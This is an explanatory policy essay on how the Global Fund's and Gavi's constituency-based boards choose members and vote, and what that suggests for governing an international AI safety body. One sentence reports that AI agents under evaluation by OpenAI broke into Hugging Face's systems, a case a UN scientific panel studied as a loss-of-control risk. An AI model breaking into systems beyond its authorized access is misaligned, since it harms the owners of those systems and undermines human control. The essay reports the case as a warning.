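# Constituency-based boards for an international AI safety body: lessons from the Global Fund and Gavi

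## What is a constituency-based board, and why consider one for AI safety?

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, are among the largest funders of health programmes in poor countries. Each has a constituency-based board, on which most members represent a constituency: a group of governments, organisations or people that shares one seat and chooses who fills it. Donor governments, recipient governments, foundations and companies hold seats on both boards. Civil society, meaning non-profit organisations and groups outside government and business, votes on both. The Global Fund also gives a vote to affected communities, meaning people living with the diseases it fights.

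Most treaty bodies let only states vote, though the International Labour Organization has seated unions and employers beside governments since 1919. Constituency-based boards have become relevant to artificial intelligence because governments and developers now openly discuss an international body to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and that body would need to be governed.

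### What a governing board does, and who can sit on one

A governing board oversees the secretariat, the permanent staff who run an institution. The board sets strategy, approves the budget, hires and can dismiss the chief executive, reads the audits, and makes decisions too large or contentious to delegate. Most matters reach the board as papers drafted by the secretariat. Members exert power mainly by rejecting these papers, amending them or attaching conditions, so the board's decisions depend heavily on whom its members answer to.

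Members of a board of states answer to their governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has a board of 35 governments, which can find a country in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. Such a board can put the weight of governments behind a decision, but their quarrels and alliances also carry over to the board.

A board of independent experts does not answer to governments. For example, the trustees of a private foundation appoint the members of the International Accounting Standards Board for their professional competence, and the board writes the accounting rules that companies in most of the world follow. It can act on technical matters without diplomatic negotiation, but its rules are binding only where a government adopts them.

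Members of a constituency-based board represent the group that chose them, but they also owe the institution a duty of care, meaning they must act for it as a whole. These obligations can conflict. For example, a member whose organisation depends on the fund's grants may have to vote on whether to cut them. Much of the debate about these boards concerns how often such conflicts arise and how the boards handle them.

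### Where the two funds came from

The Global Fund began work in January 2002. The year before, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had called for $7 billion to $10 billion a year to fight AIDS and other infectious diseases, and the G8 governments had made early pledges at their Genoa summit. The fund raises money in three-year rounds and pays for programmes that countries propose, rather than treating patients itself. By the mid-2020s it had paid out more than $60 billion. At its November 2025 summit, donors pledged $11.34 billion of the $18 billion it had sought. When the fund was created, activists had wanted seats on such a board for nearly twenty years. In the Denver Principles of 1983, Americans with AIDS demanded seats on the boards of the organisations that served them, and 42 governments endorsed a greater role for people with HIV at a Paris summit in 1994. By 2001 the demand was urgent,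 since drugs that had sharply cut AIDS deaths in rich countries were reaching almost nobody in Africa. Donors wanted a new kind of board for their own reasons. Several, especially the United States, did not want another UN agency, and they wanted to see where their money went.

Gavi launched in January 2000, two years before the Global Fund, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, with $750 million from what is now the Gates Foundation. Vaccination in the poorest countries had stalled during the 1990s, and newer vaccines, such as the one against hepatitis B, were reaching poor children many years late. Gavi pools donors' money, negotiates prices and supply with manufacturers, and helps governments buy vaccines, with each country paying a larger share as it grows richer. It has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children, and in June 2025 donors pledged over $9 billion for 2026 to 2030,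 against a target of $11.9 billion. The case for a shared board came less from protest than from the way vaccines were supplied. The World Health Organization had the technical authority, UNICEF bought the vaccines, companies made them, and charities and churches ran many of the clinics, so none of them could raise vaccination rates alone. Gavi at first had a second board of private individuals to look after the money, and merged the two in 2008, which helps to explain why its board still includes unaffiliated members, chosen for their expertise, who represent no constituency.

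People with the diseases claimed a right to a say at the Global Fund, while Gavi needed the cooperation of everyone it seated. An AI body could assign seats on either basis, but it would seat different people depending on which it chose.

### What an AI safety body might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, groups possible international tasks into four model institutions and names Gavi and the Global Fund as models for one of them. That institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be an international public-private partnership that buys or funds AI technology and spreads access to it. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries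 apply them and perhaps check compliance; its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power.

The proposal for the Collaborative borrows Gavi's purchasing model, in which Gavi funds innovation and signs bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. The proposal also has a political use, since access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries for joining a safety regime. It raises two doubts specific to AI. Underserved countries may lack the infrastructure and training to use what they receive. A general-purpose model that helps a clinic may also help an attacker, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states altogether, a choice that a fund distributing bed nets does not face.

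Nobody has since built the Collaborative at its intended scale, though the literature review *International AI Institutions* counted 49 proposals for institutions across seven models. The review added emergency response to the functions above, but left open whether such institutions should decide by consensus or simple majority. The table lists six functions an AI safety body might have and the decisions a board would face for each.

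| Function | What the board would decide | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Which findings to publish, and with what confidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Which tests and safeguards developers must apply | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspect | Where inspectors go, and what counts as a breach | IAEA |
| Approve or halt training | Whether a particular model may be trained, or trained further | None close; some governments restrict exports of AI chips |
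| Respond to incidents | Whom to warn, what to shut down, how fast | World Health Organization, whose head can declare an international emergency |
| Share benefits | Who gets access or money, and on what terms | Gavi and the Global Fund |

The experience of the Global Fund and Gavi falls almost entirely in the last row. Their boards mostly decide how to spend money. A board can correct a poor grant in the next round, but permission to train a dangerous model may be harder to take back.

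### Where things stand in December 2026

No worldwide body can inspect an AI developer, license a model or stop a training run. The existing ones only study and discuss AI. The UN set up an advisory body in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

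The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, is the nearest thing to Ho and colleagues' Commission. Yoshua Bengio, one of their co-authors, co-chairs it. Its first report, released in July, described a trap for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel examined a real case in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release for that study, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee control over more capable agents, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel has no authority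 to make anyone act on its warnings.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. Its first session took place over two days in Geneva in July (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026), and new co-chairs are planning a second.

China has gone furthest towards a standing organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no power to inspect or enforce. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation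 body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. Neither outlet names the United States as a founder. An organisation without the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do little to oversee those companies, whatever powers its charter grants.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Nobody has yet published a board design for either proposal. Chatham House's *Breaking the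 deadlock on AI governance* (2026) forecasts that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments may have to design a board in a hurry, which is a reason to study existing boards now.

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by each company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves".

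### The push to slow down

Much of the pressure for something stronger has come from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories reasoned that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, so the means of slowing down have to be shared.

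Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

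- risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use
- testing by government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block models whose safety has not kept up

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

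The waiting period matters most for the design of a board because it has a specified length. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. During the 14 days, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

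All of this is a plan for national law, and regulators or licensed testers would apply it. An international board would be involved only in the third step, coordination between rival governments, where so far the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. If such a board did have to decide whether to extend a waiting period before it ran out, it might not have a meeting scheduled in time. The boards of the Global Fund and Gavi ordinarily meet about twice a year, so a 90-day window that opened on a random date would contain a scheduled meeting roughly half the time, a 60-day window a third of the time, and a 14-day window about one time in thirteen. A board can call extra meetings or vote by email, and the civil-society seats aren't the reason meetings are infrequent. But the schedule does show that grant-making moves much more slowly than the pace AI developers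 are discussing.

### Who should decide?

The main argument for constituency seats is that people who bear a risk should help to govern it. An accident with a frontier model could hurt people in countries that have no AI developer and no influence over one. These people may also know things that ministries don't, and may more readily accept decisions they helped to make. Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism of the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Amodei was asking for a slower race while running the company that was winning it. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, as Karpf is willing to grant, someone without a stake in the race should have some power to slow it.

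The objections to a constituency-based board concern speed, expertise and the standing of governments. Ho and colleagues warned that standard-setting with many parties tends to be slow, and that urgent risks may need a smaller group of frontier AI states at first. They also feared that broad representation on a scientific commission could make it harder to reach meaningful consensus on a subject with little established science. The objection about governments is more fundamental. Governments, or at least elected ones, answer to whole populations, and only governments can pass laws or compel inspections. A charity answers to its members and funders, so it is fair to question its democratic mandate.

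In many countries, the people most at risk of AIDS were gay men, sex workers and people who inject drugs, and the law treated them as criminals. AIDS activists argued that these people's governments did not represent them in any useful sense. This argument is strong where a government is hostile or indifferent to the people at risk, and weaker where it has weighed their interests against those of others. It is debatable which case applies to AI, and the affected community is harder to define because nearly everyone is exposed.

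Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. These precedents don't settle which kind of board an AI safety body should have, because only states vote on the IAEA's board, while the Global Fund and Gavi also give votes to non-state members.

The competing claims can be tested against the record of the Global Fund and Gavi. Did the civil-society and community seats lead to better decisions, judged by what the boards then funded or refused? Did they make the boards slower, or distract them from overseeing the secretariat? Did they open the way to capture, the steering of decisions toward the interests of a funder, a regulated firm, a state or a grant recipient? The evidence consists mostly of board papers, audits, surveys and interviews, which can show that a delegation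 asked for something and that the board later did it, but not what the same board would have decided without that delegation.

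## Who sits on the two boards, and how do they choose and vote?

A civil-society delegation's influence on a board depends partly on how many votes it takes to block a decision. When every member votes, the Global Fund's three civil-society and community members need one ally to block a decision, while Gavi's only civil-society member needs nine.

### The seats

The Global Fund and Gavi boards each have 28 seats. Twenty of the Global Fund's seats carry a vote, as do all of Gavi's except the chief executive's. The table groups the voting seats by who fills them, based on the Global Fund's 2022 by-laws and Gavi's 2018 statutes. The Gavi totals match the board description that Gavi currently publishes.

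| Who fills the seat | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|
| Public donors | 8 | 5 |
| Recipient countries | 7 | 5 |
| Civil society | 2 | 1 |
| Affected communities | 1 | 0 |
| Private foundations | 1 | 1 (the Gates Foundation) |
| Companies | 1 | 2 (vaccine makers) |
| UN agencies and the World Bank | 0 | 3 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffiliated members | 0 | 9 |
| **Total votes** | **20** | **27** |
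| Seats without a vote | 8 | 1 |

The Global Fund's by-laws divide its voters into two groups of ten. The donor group contains the eight public donors, a member for private foundations and a member for the private sector. The implementer group contains the seven regional members, a member for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from developed countries, another for NGOs from developing countries, and the Communities member, who must be living with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

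Constituencies vary widely in size. The Global Fund's *Board* page shows that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each have their own seat. Canada shares one with Switzerland and Australia, and the European Commission shares one with Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain. One member represents all of West and Central Africa.

Many of the regional members do not work for a government, although they are often described as the governments' side of the implementer group. In late 2026 only three of the seven, the members for the two African constituencies and South East Asia, held posts in a health ministry. The Latin America and Caribbean member was an independent consultant, the Eastern Europe and Central Asia member worked for a health management organisation, and the Western Pacific member ran health programmes for a theatre company. Several regional members and alternates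 come from country coordinating mechanisms, the national committees in which government, civil society and others prepare a country's grant proposals. Regional members still speak for the countries that chose them, whoever employs them, but the NGO delegations may find it easier to win over those who share their background.

Eight people attend the Global Fund's board without a vote: the Chair, the Vice-Chair, the Executive Director, and representatives of the World Health Organization (WHO), UNAIDS, the World Bank (as trustee of the money), other partner organisations and smaller public donors. The smaller donors must each have pledged at least $10 million in the current fundraising round. New donors that keep their pledges high enough for two rounds can join a voting constituency, under a process described in the Global Fund's *Board Decisions*.

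At Gavi, by contrast, WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank all vote. Each has its own seat, as does the Gates Foundation. The other representative members come from constituencies, such as donor governments or vaccine makers. Vaccine makers have two seats, one for companies in industrialised countries and one for companies in developing countries, while civil society has one. Gavi also has nine unaffiliated members, who hold a third of the votes and have no equivalent at the Global Fund.

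KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, compared 14 institutions in 2022 and found that civil society held 15% of the board seats at the Global Fund, 3.5% at Gavi and none at several others. The by-laws give almost the same shares, with civil society holding three of 20 votes (15%) at the Global Fund and one of 27 (3.7%) at Gavi. KFF's director of global health policy, Jennifer Kates, is the alternate member for private foundations at the Global Fund, but anyone can repeat these counts. Seat shares alone are a poor measure of power, because their effect depends on the voting rule.

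### How the boards vote

Both boards must try to reach consensus before they vote. If that fails at the Global Fund, any voting member can call for a vote. Under the double two-thirds rule, a motion passes only if two-thirds of the members present in the donor group and two-thirds of those present in the implementer group vote for it. Each group has ten voting members, so with full attendance a motion needs seven votes in each group, and four members of either group can block it.

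The board can do business with six of the ten members of each group present, as long as the Chair or Vice-Chair also attends. The requirement within each group depends on how many members are present, as follows.

| Members of the group present | Yes votes needed | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

With full attendance, the seven regional members can outvote the two NGO members and the Communities member only if all seven agree. If two regional seats are empty, those three can block a motion on their own. This should be uncommon, since every member has an alternate.

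Abstentions also work differently on the two boards. The Global Fund's by-laws have no separate rule for them. Read literally, the by-laws count a member who attends and abstains as present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If all ten members of a group attend and six vote yes, one votes no and three abstain, the motion fails because only six of the ten voted yes.

Gavi's statutes require two-thirds of the members "present and voting" (the authoritative text is in French), so abstentions are not counted in the total. If 14 members vote yes, six vote no and seven abstain, the motion passes with 14 of 20 votes. All 27 voters belong to a single pool, and a majority of them, 14, makes a quorum. If all 27 vote, a motion needs 18 votes and ten members can block it. If only 14 vote, it needs ten votes and five members can block it.

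Gavi revised its statutes in 2020, but the voting rule appears to have stayed the same. The board paper on the revision, Gavi's *Consent Agenda* (2020), lists the articles on appointments, organisation and functions as those that received particular attention. Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), which the board took up at the same meeting, still cite the same article for the quorum and decisions.

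Decisions outside meetings follow different rules, which change who has leverage. The Global Fund can act on a no-objection basis, where a motion passes unless four members of one group object, so a member who does not reply has in effect agreed. Blocking a motion to refuse funding takes objections from four members of *each* group. The implementer group can therefore stop a grant by itself, but it can't stop a refusal unless four members of the donor group also object.

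At Gavi, a written decision normally needs the approval of every voting member, and members have at least eight business days to reply. The civil-society member can therefore veto written decisions, but has almost no power to veto decisions made at meetings. Gavi's no-objection procedure is much narrower than the Global Fund's. It covers only the annual accounts, minutes and most appointments, and a single objection stops it.

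In an emergency, Gavi's Chair can call a meeting at two business days' notice instead of the usual ten. At the Global Fund, the Chair and Vice-Chair do not vote in meetings, but between meetings they can together take urgent decisions on behalf of the board, which has 20 voting members. If they disagree, the Chair decides. They must inform the board immediately and explain the urgency.

### How likely is a proposal to pass?

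A simple probability model shows how much harder the double two-thirds rule makes it to pass a proposal. Suppose that each member votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k yes votes among n members is given by the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Take p = 0.8, so that each member supports four proposals in five, and a group of ten. The group approves if it produces seven or more yes votes:

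- seven: 120 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.201
- eight: 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.302
- nine: 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.268
- ten: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

These add up to 0.879. Both groups must approve, so the chance that the board approves is 0.879 × 0.879 = 0.773, or about 77%. The table shows the same calculation for other rules and for members who are somewhat harder to persuade.

| Rule, with everyone voting | Yes votes needed | Passes if p = 0.8 | Passes if p = 0.7 |
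|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund: two-thirds of each group of ten | 7 in each group | 77% | 42% |
| One two-thirds vote of all 20 | 14 | 91% | 61% |
| One simple majority of all 20 | 11 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Gavi: two-thirds of 27 | 18 | 97% | 73% |

The first two rules both require at least 14 yes votes, but the Global Fund's rule also depends on how the opponents are divided between the groups. A proposal with 16 supporters out of 20 passes a single two-thirds vote but fails under the double rule if its four opponents belong to the same group. The gap between the rules widens as proposals become more contentious.

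The model also estimates the effect of the three civil-society and community seats. If all three vote yes, the implementer group needs yes votes from only four of the seven regional members, which happens 97% of the time when p = 0.8. If all three vote no, the group needs all seven, which has a 21% chance (0.8⁷). With the donor group's vote included, the chance that the board approves is 85% if the three vote yes and 18% if they vote no. At Gavi, the chance of approval falls only from 98% to 94% if the civil-society member votes no instead of yes.

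Members form positions together, so their votes are not independent, and these figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting results. A schedule in Gavi's *Board papers* (2025) shows the implementing countries and the donors meeting separately on the afternoon of 2 December 2025, before the board met, then jointly for an hour and a half. If each half of the Global Fund's board voted as a bloc, with a 0.8 chance of saying yes, and the halves decided separately, a proposal would pass 64% of the time, less often than if members voted independently. If all 20 members voted together, it would pass 80% of the time.

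The model also leaves out what happens before a vote. Members read the same papers from the secretariat, which can rewrite or withdraw a proposal that is heading for defeat, so most proposals that reach a formal vote should have better odds than the table suggests. Because both boards seek consensus first, a blocking minority is likely to have most of its influence before the vote, when the secretariat has a reason to ask what four members would accept, and little of that influence will show in voting records.

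### How a seat works from the inside

At the Global Fund, each constituency designs its own process for choosing a member, though the board can set minimum standards. Members normally serve for two years, and each has an alternate who can act in the member's place. Each constituency also has a focal point, who keeps information moving between the delegation and the people it represents. A delegation can bring up to ten people to a meeting. The Global Fund gives the implementer constituencies money for staff and consultation, but according to surveys, some delegations still arrive much better prepared than others.

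The developing-country NGO delegation's work includes reporting back to its constituency. The Global Fund board met in Geneva on 8–10 July 2026, and on 20 July the delegation published *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) for civil-society and community groups that had not been there. The report covers operating expenses, procurement, the search for a new Executive Director and collaboration with Gavi, among other matters. It lets the constituency see what its member took part in, but it isn't evidence of how many groups read it or whether their reactions changed what the delegation did next.

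Gavi's constituencies also choose their own members, but the board's Governance Committee checks each choice. It can decline to nominate someone who does not meet the minimum criteria or whom the constituency chose without following its own process. The constituency can then appeal to the full board, which can uphold the committee's objection only by consensus or a two-thirds vote. Three-quarters of the remaining members can remove a member, for example for fraud, but the constituency keeps the seat and picks the successor. A constituency that leaves its seat empty for more than a year loses it unless the board grants a waiver.

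These checks are mostly light in practice. In June 2026 the committee used the no-objection procedure to recommend a new member to represent developing-country vaccine makers (Gavi 2026). Unaffiliated members are chosen differently. The Governance Committee decides which skills the board lacks, such as accounting, law or fundraising, and finds candidates. The board then appoints them, so in effect it chooses a third of its own voters.

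The boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The Global Fund has three standing committees, for strategy, for audit and finance, and for ethics and governance. Aidspan, a watchdog that follows the fund, reported in *Global Fund Board Approves Changes to the Rules Governing Committees* that the board had added two voting members to each. In 2020 Gavi had five committees, and under its procedures each board member sat on at least one and normally no more than three. A Gavi constituency can also send a committee delegate who is neither its board member nor the alternate. This lets a constituency with one seat bring a second person into the discussion before a proposal reaches the board.

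In autumn 2025 Gavi's civil-society constituency looked for a representative for the Programme and Policy Committee. Global Health Hub Germany's *Call for Nominations* (2025) required nominees to have excellent English and to come from a registered non-profit organisation that worked on immunisation or health systems and promised to free at least 25% of their time. These conditions are reasonable for someone who has to read hundreds of pages of policy papers. The constituency is open to many organisations, but the conditions favour those with enough money to spare a member of staff, and they exclude groups that cannot register, possibly because their government refuses to let them.

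Members also have to reconcile their constituency's interests with their duty of care to the institution. The Global Fund's by-laws require them to act in good faith in the fund's best interests, but "subject to their respective representative roles". Gavi's statutes release members from any decision that would conflict with the rules and principles of the organisations they represent. Both texts leave members room to put their constituency first. When Gavi's Governance Committee discussed duties of care and loyalty in April 2025, the secretariat conceded that it could not check compliance in detail and hoped for a common understanding instead, according to the *Governance Committee meeting minutes* (2025).

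Gavi's Governance Committee recently reviewed governance aspects of the civil-society constituency's model and the principles by which the constituency organises itself. The *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026), written for the July board meeting, mentions this review but gives no findings or recommendations, so the review provides no evidence that the model works well or badly. The report also describes plans for an outside evaluation of the whole board, which the committee wants to be more ambitious than earlier ones.

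The seats can also lead to higher office. Javier Hourcade Bellocq became Vice-Chair of the Global Fund's board in October 2026, alongside Erna Solberg, the former prime minister of Norway, as Chair. He rose through the Communities and the Latin America and Caribbean constituencies, and served on the Strategy Committee and the Technical Review Panel, the experts who assess grant applications. As Vice-Chair he acts in a personal capacity and has no vote, so his appointment did not give the Communities constituency an extra one. But he helps run the meetings and shares the power to act between them. His is a single case, so it doesn't show how often community representatives rise this far.

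### The dispute over African seats

A 2025 article in the journal *BMJ Global Health* contrasted the 71% of the Global Fund's money that Africa receives with the 10% of votes it holds. The by-laws give one seat to each of the six WHO regions and one extra to Africa, so Africa has two of the 20 votes. People with the diseases won seats on the argument that those who live with a decision should help to make it, and the case for more African seats applies the same argument to countries.

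The 10% figure excludes some Africans on the board. The Eastern Mediterranean member is a Tunisian doctor, and the Communities member works in South Africa, although neither speaks for sub-Saharan governments. If votes were allotted in proportion to money received, donors might ask for votes in proportion to money given. The United States has historically supplied about a third of the fund's budget but has only one of the 20 votes. The board's two equal halves are a compromise between these claims, and reopening one would probably reopen the other.

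The voting arithmetic is another reason. Suppose the board added two African seats to the implementer group and changed nothing else. The group would have 12 members, and a motion would need eight of their votes, so five members could block it. The four African members would still be one vote short of blocking a motion. The two NGO members and the Communities member, who need one ally to block a motion today, would need two. If the donors then demanded two more seats to keep the two groups equal, the board would grow to 24 voting members. Africa's share of the votes would rise to 17%, and donors would keep their separate veto.

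Moving a seat from another region would avoid enlarging the board but would take a vote from countries that also depend on the fund. Africa would then have three votes in the implementer group and need one ally to block a decision, whereas it now has two votes and needs two allies. It still could not pass anything that four donors opposed. More African seats would therefore mainly change the balance among recipients, and shifting power from donors to recipients would require changing the double two-thirds rule.

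The Implementing Country Caucus, made up of the governments that receive Gavi's support, has similarly asked for stronger representation on Gavi's board, more committee leadership and more diverse unaffiliated members. Minutes of the March *Governance Committee meeting* (2026) show that members weighed greater participation against the drawbacks of a larger board, and that some hoped to strengthen these countries' voice without adding seats. Because Gavi counts all votes in one pool, an extra seat would dilute every other member's vote equally, including civil society's.

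The committee's chair, Omar Abdi, suggested the smaller step of considering someone from an implementing country as the next Vice-Chair. allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reported that in July the board named Mekdes Daba, Ethiopia's health minister, to the post, which includes chairing the Governance Committee. Under the 2020 procedures, a representative member who becomes Vice-Chair stops voting and arguing for the constituency, and an alternate does both instead. The implementing countries gained influence over agendas and appointments, but they still have five votes out of 27.

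## Did civil-society and community seats improve decisions?

The Global Fund's civil-society and community members helped change the rules on who takes part in its work and who can receive its money. There is much weaker evidence that these changes improved health. Gavi later adopted a similar funding rule, although civil society has only one of the 27 votes on its board, so blocking power can't fully explain such rule changes.

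### What would count as an improvement?

Civil-society and community seats might help a board make decisions that better fit the needs of the people it serves. To show this, an evaluator would need to know what those people needed and what happened to them after the decision. The evaluator would also need to compare the board with a similar one, or with itself before a seat gained its vote.

Civil-society and community seats might also lead more people to accept a board's decisions. The best evidence of this would be governments and grant recipients following decisions they had argued against. Agreement in the boardroom is weaker evidence, since both boards try to reach consensus on every decision.

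Civil-society and community groups with board seats have a reason to campaign for the fund, so the seats might bring in more money. Testing this would require comparing the fund's pledges with those to a similar fund that has no such seats.

Delegations' own reports can't settle these questions. In May 2025 the Global Fund's board narrowed the Technical Review Panel's work on grant applications. *Key outcomes from the 53rd Global Fund Board Meeting*, by the Developing Country NGO (DCNGO) Delegation, says the delegation insisted that the panel keep warning about human rights and gender inequality. To find evidence of influence, a researcher would have to compare the secretariat's draft with the text the board approved.

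### The vote for affected communities

When the Global Fund began work, its Communities delegation sat on the board without a vote. In October 2003 the board asked a committee how the delegation could gain one "without affecting the existing voting mechanism" (*Sixth Board Meeting*, 2003).

The donor and implementer groups had nine votes each, and the committee had to address the imbalance that a tenth implementer vote would create. Rivers (2004), in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, an article for Aidspan's newsletter, described two ideas that members discussed in the hallways that March. One was to add a donor seat at the same time. The other was to split the board into three groups of seven (donor governments, recipient governments, and a civil-society group that included companies and foundations) and require four votes from each. Under the second plan, the two NGO members and the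 Communities member would have needed one more vote from their own group to veto a motion, and might have had to seek it from a company or a foundation instead of a recipient country.

On 30 June 2004 the Global Fund's board gave the communities delegation a vote, effective immediately. The board announced in the same decision, *Voting Rights for Communities* (2004), that it would add a donor seat to balance this vote once a large enough new donor appeared. By 2007 the board had its present 20 votes. Neither Rivers nor the decision names anyone who opposed the change.

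The table shows the effect of the extra vote within the implementer group. The last two rows use the earlier simple model, with p = 0.8 for each regional member.

| Implementer group, everyone voting | Before 30 June 2004 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 | 10 |
| Yes votes needed | 6 | 7 |
| Votes needed to block | 4 | 4 |
| NGO and Communities votes | 2 | 3 |
| Allies they need to block | 2 | 1 |
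| Chance the group approves if they all vote yes | 97% | 97% |
| Chance the group approves if they all vote no | 58% | 21% |

Before the change, the regional members could lose one of their seven votes and still pass a motion that both NGO members opposed. Afterwards, they needed all seven to pass one that all three delegations opposed. The new vote therefore made it much easier for the three delegations to block a motion, but no easier to pass one.

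*Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund* (Kates, Michaud and Isbell 2022), a KFF comparison of 14 health and related institutions, drew on governing documents and 22 interviews. Interviewees cited the blocking arithmetic as a key reason civil society has so much influence at the Global Fund. Many of them had held civil-society seats, however, and people tend to overrate the importance of positions they have held.

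It is also unclear whether the seat improved decisions for everyone it was meant to represent. The board's 2004 rule allowed a representative from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. But the delegation's by-laws, reproduced in *An Evolving Partnership* (a 2007 Global Fund report on its work with civil society), required the board member to be living with HIV and come from the global South. The report also noted that malaria lacked a "critical mass" of civil-society advocates, and linked this to the low success rate of malaria proposals. If the seat improved decisions, it may have done so much more for people with HIV than for those at risk of malaria, which mostly kills young children in Africa.

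### An argument civil society lost, then won

At the same June 2004 meeting, civil society lost an argument about the national committees that prepare grant proposals. The fund expected these committees to include NGOs and people with the diseases, but some did not. At a January board meeting, Milly Katana, who represented developing-country NGOs, had already raised the partnership between governments and NGOs on the committees. She spoke for all three civil-society and community delegations, according to Aidspan's *On the Role of NGOs*.

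In June the board considered proposed requirements for the committees' composition and operation. After what Rivers (2004) called an "animated debate", it changed them all to recommendations. The main argument against firm rules was country ownership, the principle that each country should run its own programmes. Rivers did not report whether or how individual members voted.

The defeat lasted less than a year. In July 2004, 400 people met in Bangkok for the fund's first Partnership Forum, held every two years to comment on its work, and called for requirements. Rivers reported in *Governance* that these views "definitely were a factor" in the board's November decision. By June 2005 the fund was using the requirements to decide which proposals and renewals were eligible for money.

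Pressure from donors and from the forum explains the reversal better than the vote the Communities delegation had gained since the defeat. That vote had only made it easier to block motions, and the supporters of the requirements needed to pass one. In its own account, the Global Fund also credits other supporters, including donors. The delegations did help to keep the subject on the agenda.

A Center for Global Development commentary on the fund's five-year evaluation reported that countries had more ownership of their programmes, mostly because of the committees, and that civil society took a larger part. But it criticized the results in countries, which the new model was supposed to transform. Steve Radelet and Bilal Siddiqi's 2007 study of 140 grants, published in *The Lancet*, found no statistically significant link between a grant's performance rating and the quality of the country's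 committee as measured by a survey. Those grants had already come up for renewal, so countries had probably designed most of them before the requirements took effect. The study is therefore a weak test of the requirements, but it doesn't support the idea that a better committee produces a better grant.

Civil society has never held the share of Global Fund board votes it first asked for. When governments were designing the fund in 2001, a worldwide consultation of NGOs recommended that NGOs hold at least 30% of the votes. They began with two of 18 (11%), and the Communities vote later raised this to three of 20 (15%). The consultation also asked for equal representation of donors and recipients and for UN agencies to sit without a vote, and the founders agreed to both.

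### Grants for governments and non-governments side by side

The clearest case of civil-society members shaping a Global Fund decision is dual-track financing, a policy under which a country's proposal should name one principal recipient from government and another from outside it. A principal recipient is the organisation that signs the grant agreement and manages the money.

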